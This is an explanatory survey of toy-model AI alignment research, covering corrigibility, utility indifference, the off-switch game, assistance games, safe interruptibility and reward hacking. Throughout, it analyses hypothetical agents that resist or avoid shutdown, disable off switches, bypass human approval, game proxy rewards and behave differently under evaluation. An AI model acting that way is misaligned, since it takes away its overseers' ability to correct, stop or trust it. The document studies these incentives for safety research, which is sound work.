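# Toy-model solutions to alignment problems and whether they transfer to real systems

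## What a toy solution is and what it would mean for it to transfer

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Since about 2014, much of its technical work has used toy settings, which are simple enough for a researcher to solve or inspect completely. Examples include agents on boards of a few dozen squares, single decisions with known payoffs, games involving images of handwritten digits, and neural networks small enough to examine weight by weight. A toy result is a theorem or experiment in such a setting.

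In 2014 nobody had a system that could plausibly resist shutdown, so anyone who wanted to study the problem had to study a model of it. Toy models also require few resources, and they allow a kind of certainty that large systems do not. But that certainty rests on assumptions that the model's author chooses.

From early on, researchers hoped that solutions found in toy settings would also work in real systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a research agenda, proposed testing in stages whether agents can avoid incidental damage. Researchers would first build a toy environment with a simple goal, such as moving a block, and put many vases in the way to see whether the agent could learn to spare them without explicit instruction. They would then try real environments, and finally applications new to the method. Transfer means getting at least some of the way through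 these stages. A solution transfers when researchers use something first shown in a toy setting in their work on large trained networks, and have evidence that it still works there.

### A small world, solved completely

Many toy models are Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP models choice over time with four parts: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is), and rewards, which are numbers the agent collects along the way. The transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A gridworld is a small MDP drawn as a board on which an agent moves from square to square. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes a robot on such a board that, when it tries to go forward, has a small probability of staying where it is and another of turning left. The person who builds the system also designs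 the reward, with a goal in mind.

In the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) works through a very small gridworld, a column of five squares. The top and bottom squares end the game, and the three between them are labeled A, B and C from the top down. The agent can move up or down. It gets a reward of 1 for entering the bottom square and no reward for anything else.

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does, such as "always move down". We usually compare policies by their return, which is the sum of future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay.

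G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return from that state. If γ is 0.9 and the agent always moves down, C has value 1, B has value 0.9 and A has value 0.81. The choice of γ matters even here. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so A and B both have value 0 and the agent can't use the values to choose a move from either. At γ = 1 delay does not reduce the return, so an agent in B gets the same return whether it goes straight down or wanders up to A first.

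The best achievable values satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

In words, a state is worth the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads, averaged over the possible next states. The equation can be solved by value iteration, which starts by assuming that every square is worth 0 and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. After one sweep (A, B, C) are worth (0, 0, 1). After two they are worth (0, 0.9, 1), after three (0.81, 0.9, 1), and a fourth sweep changes nothing. The best policy takes the action with the highest value in each square. In B, moving down is worth 0.9 and moving up is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, so the agent should move down.

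Solving a toy problem completely means proving what the best agent does. For example, checking three squares is enough to prove that the best agent never enters the top square.

An agent can use reinforcement learning when it doesn't know the transition probabilities and rewards in advance. It tries actions, mostly the ones that look best so far and occasionally a random one, and adjusts its estimates or its policy to favor actions that led to higher reward. In a small enough world, a table can hold the estimates, with one entry for each state and action, and several table-based methods are proven to converge to the right values.

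### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Making a language model takes two broad phases.

In pre-training, the developers show the network existing text and adjust the weights so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes the objective as a sum, over all positions in the text, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. The adjusting is done by gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how the error would change if that weight moved slightly, and then it moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

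θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the error and η for the step size. If there were a single weight at 3 and the error were its square, the slope would be 6, and a step size of 0.1 would take the weight to 2.4, then to 1.92, and so on toward 0. A real training run does the same with billions of weights at once, and these steps determine what the network computes without anyone writing it down.

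The leading companies publish little about their training runs, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for two models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion weights. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the other on long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors.

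The second phase, post-training, took only about 9 days. It began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the network imitates example answers. Training on pairs of answers then raised the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that Olmo 3 consumed, divides into two jobs. One set of processors generates answers to prompts, and another updates the weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Generating the answers takes most of the time and energy.

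The rewards come from three kinds of sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and its score serves as the reward. In RLAIF, an AI judge replaces the people. The third source is an automatic check. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a recent open model, describes a reinforcement-learning stage whose rewards come from checking or running the model's output. To earn the reward, a mathematical answer must match the known one, and a program must pass every test case.

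The gridworld vocabulary still fits language models. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, the policy is the model itself, and the goal is still to raise expected reward. I think this shared formal description is a large part of why toy results looked as if they should carry over. But the two settings differ in at least four ways that matter.

### Where real training departs from the toy

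The first difference is that in real training, nobody knows whether the reward is right. In a toy environment, the designer writes down the true goal, so any gap between the reward and the goal can be measured. For instance, the gridworld suite in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) pairs each visible reward with a hidden function that scores what the designers actually wanted. Real training has no such function. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) starts from the premise that the true reward is out of reach and that learning uses a proxy built from noisy human preferences or a hand-written objective.

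The resulting failure is reward hacking, in which a system scores highly on the measured reward but fails at the intended task. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and therefore shuts its eyes. If its reward instead depends on how much bleach it uses, which usually goes along with clean floors, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Automatic checks reduce the difference between the measured reward and the intended task but don't eliminate it, because a program can pass every test by recognizing the test cases and printing the expected outputs.

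In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. This is a very strong condition. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, so if two rewards assign different weights, some change in behaviour will generally raise one sum and lower the other. If all policies are allowed, including randomized ones, the condition holds only when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order or when one reward is constant and so provides no training signal.

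That result concerns all possible policies, which is a strict standard for a practical system. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser one. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and defines reward hacking as training on the proxy that produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. A flawed reward is therefore acceptable if training on it does no net harm. But applying this test still requires some independent estimate of the true reward.

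The second difference is the policy. The solved gridworld agent compares the values of its actions and takes the one with the highest value. Some toy models go further and assume a utility maximizer, an idealized agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value under a fixed, explicit utility function. A trained language model is a network whose weights gradient descent has pushed toward rewarded outputs. It may or may not contain anything that works like a utility function, and training usually stops well short of the best possible policy, so applying a theorem about optimal agents to it requires a further argument.

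Even learning rules that are guaranteed to converge when estimates are stored in a table lose that guarantee when a neural network produces the estimates. Correcting one table entry leaves the others unchanged, but a network's estimates share weights, so correcting one shifts many others, including some that the next correction will rely on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists "assuming tabular convergence transfers to neural networks" among the practical pitfalls for students.

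Third, a real system has too many states to list. Adding one on-off switch to a gridworld doubles the number of states, and adding thirty multiplies it by more than a billion. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of just ten tokens, and Olmo 3 accepts texts of up to 65,000 tokens. Any method that sums over states, or needs to visit each one many times, therefore has to be replaced by an approximation. The text also shows only part of the situation. A model working on someone's computer receives the output of its commands and has to infer the rest, whereas a gridworld agent usually observes the whole grid.

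The last difference is that a pre-trained model starts with knowledge of the world. It has processed a great deal of text about off switches, examiners and vases before it receives its first reward, whereas a table full of zeros contains nothing about them. This knowledge can make a toy problem easier, since a model that has absorbed ordinary human expectations may leave the vase alone without any special penalty. It can also spoil an experiment. Ettinger and colleagues warn that when test questions have leaked into earlier training data, a spurious reward can work as well as a true one, because the training draws out answers the model already had. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release about an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use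 and change their behaviour accordingly, which an agent with a blank table cannot do at the start of training.

### What can carry over, and how to tell

"Did it transfer?" is too coarse a question, because a toy result can contain several things, and some transfer better than others. Five of them are worth distinguishing.

- A theorem holds wherever its premises hold. If a proof requires the agent to try every action in every state without limit, it guarantees nothing about a model that will hardly ever meet the same conversation twice.
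- An algorithm can work where its proof does not apply. Whether it does is an empirical matter, and somebody has to run it on a large network to find out.
- A measure is a quantity that researchers can compute, such as how many states remain reachable after an action. To carry over, it needs a workable estimate where nobody can count the states, and the estimate still has to track whatever made the original interesting.
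- A concept is a distinction or a name for a failure. Concepts travel most easily and are the hardest to credit, since people facing the same failure in a large system might well have named it themselves.
- A test problem is a situation that exposes a failure, such as a shortcut that breaks something. Researchers can rebuild it with a language model in the agent's place, even if the original solution stays behind.

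The evidence for transfer also comes in grades. The weakest is citation as inspiration, where later work on large networks names the toy result as a source but none of its findings depend on it. This shows influence, but not transfer as defined above. The next grade is a trial on a large network with a reported outcome. A failed trial also counts here, and it can be more informative than a success if it shows which assumption broke. The highest grade is regular use, where people who build, test or study large models routinely rely on the solution, and not only in papers about it.

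The grades have two limitations. Regular use of a method shows that practitioners find it worth using, but not that it solves the problem its inventors had in mind. An algorithm devised for safety may stay in use because it makes products better. Companies also do not publish everything they do, so a method with no public record of use may still have users.

Each case below covers what the toy result assumed, whether real training meets those assumptions, which of the five things transferred, and which grade the evidence reaches as of late 2026.

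## Shutdown and deference in models of utility maximizers, from 2014

The off switch was one of the first alignment problems to get a formal toy model. A utility maximizer that understands its situation has a reason to keep running, even if nobody programmed it to care about its own survival, because it will usually achieve less of its goal if it is shut down. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) turned this argument into a small decision problem. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, and they study shutdown because it is the crudest form of correction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where three of the four worked, announced their report as describing a new problem area.

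### The shutdown problem and utility indifference

The model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which and acts again. The programmers start with two utility functions. U_N describes the normal task and may contain mistakes, which is why there is a button. U_S rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into one function U, such that an agent maximizing U would

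- shut down if they press the button,
- not try to prevent them from pressing it,
- not try to get the button pressed,
- build other agents only if those agents obey shutdown commands too, and
- otherwise pursue U_N.

The obvious combination applies U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. It fails because the agent has an incentive to make the more valuable outcome more likely. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 0.5. The agent can also interfere to change that chance to either 0.1 or 0.9, but doing so lowers the value of normal operation to 9. If shutting down is worth 4, leaving the button alone yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, while making a press unlikely yields 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so the agent tries to prevent a press. If shutting down is worth 20, leaving the button alone yields 15 and making a press likely yields 18.9, so the agent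 tries to bring about its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues point out that it might do this by deliberately causing harm until somebody presses the button.

At exactly 10, the agent gains nothing from either kind of interference. But a fixed number won't stay right, because the agent's prospects change. If shutdown and normal operation start out equally valuable and the agent then wins a lottery, normal operation becomes worth more and the incentive to resist shutdown returns.

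Utility indifference replaces the fixed number with a correction that moves with the agent's prospects. The idea came from a technical report by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The LessWrong wiki entry *Utility indifference* calls it the first proposal that anyone made for solving the shutdown problem. In the three-step model it looks like this, where a₁ is the agent's first action and E stands for expected value:

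U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press, a₁] − E[U_S | press, a₁]

The correction f adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. For every first action, both branches then have the same expected utility, so the agent will not give up any utility, however little, to change the chance of a press. Because f does not depend on the second action, an agent whose button has been pressed still takes the action that maximizes U_S, which is to shut down.

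This meets some of the listed requirements, but Soares and colleagues found two ways it goes wrong. Both arise because the agent picks its first action exactly as if it were certain that nobody will press the button.

An agent with that certainty has no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working. For example, it might run a construction site and write the software for the heavy machines. Making the machines halt on command would take a little extra work, which would lower U_N slightly. Since f cancels any penalty that U_S attaches to machines that keep going, the agent would leave the feature out.

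In the other failure, U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails. If the arm exists and the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the formula values building the arm at 10. The agent therefore builds it, even though doing so doesn't make heads more likely. With higher stakes, the same reasoning would lead the agent to take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in every case but the best one.

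Soares and colleagues thought that a better treatment of counterfactuals might fix the coin problem. They saw no easy fix for the construction site, since an agent that behaves exactly like a U_N maximizer until the button is pressed will not devote any resources to staying easy to stop. Their paper left the problem open. They also said they did not expect to install such a button in a real machine. They offered "toy models through which to gain a better understanding" of bad incentives, and expected the eventual theory to look nothing like theirs. Thornley (2024) was still urging philosophers and decision theorists to work on the problem, while describing it as more of an engineering problem than a philosophical one.

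### The off-switch game

Soares and colleagues had also considered making the agent uncertain about its utility function, but rejected it. They imagined an agent that must maximize people's inner satisfaction and doesn't know whether opiates or stimulants produce more of it. The agent would study that question but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) got a more hopeful result by changing what the uncertainty is about. Its robot tries to maximize the human's utility without knowing exactly what that is, and treats the human's use of the off switch as evidence about that utility.

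The robot has an action in mind whose value to the human is u. The human knows u and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the switch, for a payoff of u. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, in which case the human either allows it (payoff u) or switches the robot off (payoff 0). Both players receive the same payoff. If π(u) is the probability that the human allows an action of value u, the robot's incentive to wait is

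Δ = E[π(u) · u] − max(E[u], 0)

A flawless human allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative, so waiting yields the average of max(u, 0). Since max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, its average is at least as large as the payoff from acting or from switching off, and Δ is never negative. If the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative, Δ is positive and waiting is the only best choice.

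As an example, take an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring to a flawless human yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, since the human blocks the bad case. Now let the human make the wrong call with probability e. The good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so deferring yields

6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e

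This falls to 2, the value of acting, at e = 0.4. The robot would also be wrong 40% of the time if it acted on its own, so in this example it should defer as long as the human errs less often than it would. As the robot becomes more confident, the human error rate it should tolerate falls.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a flawless human | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
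| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A robot that is certain of an action's value gains nothing by deferring to a human. If it knows the action is worth 10, a flawless human would only approve what it was already going to do, and any chance of human error makes deferring worse than acting. If it knows the action is worth −10, its best option is to switch itself off.

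The human's choice also has to depend on u. If the switch went off at random, as in a lightning strike, waiting would only mix the payoffs of acting and switching off, and could never beat the better of the two. For a robot whose belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues separate these effects:

Δ = σ² E[π′(u)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how quickly the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the human's knowledge, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

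So the robot should not always defer, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognize. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch. Designers also can't make the robot safe just by making it more uncertain about what people want, because a robot that knows too little about this is useless. In the model, usefulness falls faster with uncertainty when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) summarizes the result as a fine balance between a robot too sure of itself to accept correction from a fallible human and one too unsure to be useful.

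### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The off-switch game is a special case of a model that *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had introduced a few months earlier. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior, assuming the behavior is close to optimal. A robot that watched people make coffee and adopted the inferred reward would try to get coffee for itself. It would also miss much of what people could teach it, because making coffee efficiently is a poor way to show someone how to make it.

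In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and a robot act in the same Markov decision process. The reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, and the robot starts with a probability distribution over it. Both receive the same reward, so the human has a reason to teach the robot about θ and the robot has a reason to learn.

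In one of the paper's examples, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ the value of a staple. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, giving up a little immediate reward to give the robot better information about θ.

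Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a grid, using 500 randomly drawn reward functions. A simulated human steered the robot before it had to act alone. The robot behaved better after demonstrations chosen to be informative than after demonstrations that collected the most reward.

Solving the general two-player problem takes an enormous amount of computation. The CIRL paper proves that, because θ is the only private information, the game reduces to a problem for a single decision maker, whose number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. That problem is still hard, and the reduction assumes that the human and the robot can agree on a joint strategy in advance, which the paper calls infeasible in reality. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made larger games solvable,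 including a cooking game in which the human sometimes waits because picking an ingredient would mislead the robot about the recipe. The paper still describes the method as far from ready for the real world.

Researchers now usually call models of this family assistance games.

### Errors in the robot's model

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about u are sound. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examined what happens when they are not, since a bug is a common reason for wanting to switch a machine off. In his example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a safe alternative is worth 1. With probability 0.1, the programmers have made a sign error and the robot computes 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because it calculates that the action is worth more than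 the alternative for either value of θ. In the 5% of cases where the formula is wrong and θ is 1, the human gets −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other 95% of cases can contribute at most 1.9, so the expected value is negative whatever the human orders.

A shutdown button does not help, because the faulty robot regards the order to stop as a mistake. If the programmers hard-code obedience to that order, the human can get an expected value of 0.9 by requesting the safe action and stopping the robot if it does anything else. But this works only as long as the robot can't avoid situations where the button works. Carey tried to fix this with a simple form of utility indifference, which worked if avoiding the button left the robot slightly worse off but failed if it left the robot slightly better off.

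Carey does not dispute the theorem. He argues that a shutdown mechanism should require as little as possible to be correct, ideally only one small, verified module, whereas the off-switch argument requires the whole prior and reward model to be correct.

One reply is to let the robot doubt its written reward as well. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) does this by treating the designer's written reward as evidence about the one they intended. If Alice tested her robot only on maps without lava, the omission of lava from her reward is weak evidence about whether she minds the robot driving into it. This approach handles many ordinary omissions. But the robot still needs a prior over what Alice might have intended and a model of how she writes rewards, and a mistake in either brings back Carey's problem.

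### Fully updated deference

A robot can also lose its reason to defer by learning. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the alignment explainer site Arbital, describes an AI that thinks one of three utility functions is the right one. It begins to pursue the first, sees its programmers walking toward the off switch, and concludes that the right one must be the second or the third. If a compromise between those two would score 40 on either, but people would reach 70 on the right one without the AI, the AI should let them switch it off.

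But the AI may also be able to avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that one. If this would score 95, the AI prefers it to shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had admitted this weakness in their own game, where the switch is the robot's only source of information. They wrote that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

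A designer could try to make it impossible for the AI to work out which utility function is right. Arbital replies that if people's behavior reflects the right function, the AI can learn it by watching them, and if their behavior does not reflect it, the AI has no reason to defer to them.

Defenders of assistance games can answer that an AI which has truly learned what people want no longer needs an off switch, and that people too would rather have 95 than 70. Arbital concedes that a prior that reliably led to human values would solve most of the problem. The dispute is about whether anyone can write such a prior, and about what the switch is for. MIRI's researchers wanted corrigibility as insurance against a wrong prior, which would leave the fully updated AI confidently pursuing the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a lay account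 of the argument between MIRI and the Berkeley group behind assistance games, describes an AI set on filling the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The AI is uncertain about the color, but its prior contains no possibility that people don't want the paperclips, so it can learn only about the color from their protests.

This objection seems right about what the theorem shows. The robot has an incentive to defer only while people know something that it cannot learn more easily another way.

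### When the robot knows things the human does not

The original game also gives the human all the relevant knowledge. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption and kept the shared payoff and the rational human. In their main example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

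| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other strategy matches it. So even a perfectly cooperative assistant with a perfectly rational human sometimes bypasses the switch.

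Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, or if it can pass on everything it has observed. When neither condition holds, giving the human more information can, counterintuitively, make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks less often when the human sees the full version number instead of just its first digit. Adding a limited channel for messages can also make it ask less often.

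Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the switch matters even when the assistant does it only to get the human a better result. The payoff in the model may leave out part of what people care about, they write, so the strategy that maximizes it may not be the one people would choose. Garber and colleagues also note that the original results assume that asking the human doesn't reduce the payoff. In the table above, deferring to a flawless human at 99% confidence gains only 0.1, so a robot would not ask if asking reduced the payoff by more than that.

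### From small games to trained assistants

In the largest test of these ideas so far, *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant to help a user build houses in Minecraft without being told which house the user has in mind. With more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, the hidden states in the CIRL paper's reduction cannot be listed, so the assistant needs approximate planning and a good model of how people build. It outperformed assistants trained by imitation and by standard reinforcement learning without planning, so the old complaint that assistance games work only in tiny worlds no longer holds. But the trial did not test whether the assistant would allow itself to be switched off, and a set of possible houses, however large, is much easier to specify than a set of possible human values.

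*AssistanceZero* presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF. For the off-switch theorem to apply to a language model, the model would need uncertainty like that of the robot in the game, which holds an explicit probability distribution over utility functions and revises it when someone reaches for the switch. In RLHF, the policy gets only a single score from the reward model for each answer. The developers may be very unsure whether the scores are right, but their doubt does not become part of the policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in the off-switch paper that an agent that cannot learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if the average reward were the true one. Training several reward models and measuring their disagreement does not change this if the policy still receives one number.

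A language model may well stop when a user tells it to, because training rewards it for following instructions. It can also ask what a user wants, much as the robot in a CIRL game would. But these are habits acquired in training, and the theorem guarantees nothing about them. Researchers have to test how far they extend, for instance by trying to shut models down in the middle of a task.

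## Safe interruptibility, 2016: learners that do not come to avoid being stopped

The robot in the off-switch game reasons about why somebody might switch it off. An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid its off switch without such reasoning, because interrupted runs earn less reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or go out and carry boxes in. Carrying boxes in is more important, so it earns a higher reward. But it rains half the time, and someone then has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it gets no reward for the trip. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors.

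Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward for the task is already correct, so the agent should learn nothing from being stopped, whereas the robot in the off-switch game should learn from an interruption. An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not teach it to avoid or seek interruption.

### The definition

To the warehouse robot, the shutdown looks like part of the world, much like the rain. Orseau and Armstrong move it into the agent. When the operator presses the button, the agent's own policy π gives way for a while to an interruption policy, such as "stop all motion", and the agent records the resulting actions as if it had chosen them. In a Markov decision process, the probability that the agent takes action a in state s becomes

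θₜ I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θₜ I(s)) π(a|s)

Here π_INT is the interruption policy, I(s) is the probability that state s calls for an interruption, and θₜ is a cap between 0 and 1 that rises toward 1 during training.

A policy π is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, some schedule for θₜ lets π become optimal for the task without interruptions. This means that if interruptions stopped after the history the interrupted agent has produced, the gap between the reward π would earn from there and the reward the best policy would earn must shrink to zero as that history grows. A weaker version requires only the gap's average over time to shrink to zero. Under either version, an agent that has been stopped many times should end up acting as if nobody will ever stop it again.

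### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether a learner has this property depends on a detail of how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table Q(s,a) of how much reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Suppose the agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The two updates are

Q-learning: Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

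Sarsa: Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ Q(s′,a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions a′ available in s′, so it is off-policy: it learns the value of the best available actions whatever the agent does. Sarsa is on-policy because it uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes next, and so learns the value of the agent's own behavior.

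Suppose an agent can take a route through a corridor or a detour worth 8. In the corridor, going on earns 10 and stopping earns 0. The operator never interrupts the detour but makes the agent stop in the corridor half the time. There is no discounting. Both algorithms correctly learn that in the corridor, going on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. They differ on what entering the corridor is worth:

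- Q-learning always updates toward the larger of 10 and 0, even on runs where the operator stopped the agent. It values the route at 10 and keeps taking it.
- Sarsa updates toward 10 after half the trips and toward 0 after the other half. It values the route at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and takes the detour.

If the interruptions continue, Sarsa earns more because the detour yields a reward of 8, while the route yields only 5 on average. A safely interruptible agent has to give up that extra reward.

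Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also present Safe Sarsa, a slightly modified version that is safely interruptible. It draws a′ from the agent's own policy, even when the operator has just forced a different action. In the example, it would value the route at 10, as Q-learning does.

The positive results require an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and rewards that stay within fixed bounds. The learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The agent must gradually stop exploring but still try every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions.

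The last condition is the reason for the cap θₜ. If the operator always stopped the agent in the corridor, the agent would never discover that going on is worth 10. One schedule that works is θₜ = 1 − c/log t, where c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps, which is a lot for an emergency stop. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but leaves the agent fewer chances to explore. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θₜ could approach 1 faster without losing the guarantee.

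They also prove the weaker property for an idealized agent, far beyond what any real computer could run, that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offer this result as a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, calls the paper groundbreaking but treats interruptibility as only one subproblem of corrigibility. With several learners, interrupting one can affect what the others learn, and *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adapts the definition to that case.

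### The off-switch gridworld

These proofs cover tabular learners. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the same idea on small neural networks, in one of a suite of environments for different safety problems. The agent has to walk through a narrow corridor to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. Half the time, one square in the corridor holds the agent until the episode ends. A button elsewhere disables the interruption, but reaching it makes the path longer. The agent can earn the most by pressing the button, though the designers wanted it to leave the button alone.

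Two agents each trained for a million steps. A2C, an on-policy method that adjusts the policy directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions and took the short path, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts.

This result depended on two choices in how Leike and colleagues set up Rainbow. First, when an interruption overrode the agent's move, Rainbow updated its estimate for the move that actually happened. If it had instead updated its estimate for the move it proposed, it would have attributed the effects of the interruption to the corridor. In the earlier example, even Q-learning would then value going on at 5 and take the detour. Second, they switched off Rainbow's standard multi-step learning, because it makes the algorithm partly on-policy. So a network can be safely interruptible, but an ordinary implementation could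 easily lose that property.

### Which next action the update uses

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that Leike and colleagues were not quite right to explain the difference as one between on-policy and off-policy learning. They add to the Markov decision process a function, P(a|π,s), for the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. The resulting modified-action Markov decision process covers interruptions, hardware faults, safety filters and supervisors who inspect the policy before letting the agent act.

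In an ordinary Markov decision process, the usual ways of stating the learning objective all lead to the same best policies, but they can lead to different ones when something can modify the agent's actions. Sarsa then splits into two algorithms, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa updates using the next action the policy would choose, while Empirical Sarsa uses the one that gets executed. Both are on-policy, but the choice of next action affects what they learn. Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa, converges to the same values as Q-learning.

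The experiments reran the off-switch gridworld and added a second gridworld, in which a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes the agent's later moves erratic. They also included evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward.

| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
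| Q-learning | The best one in the table | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one executed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | None, only total reward counts | Yes | No |

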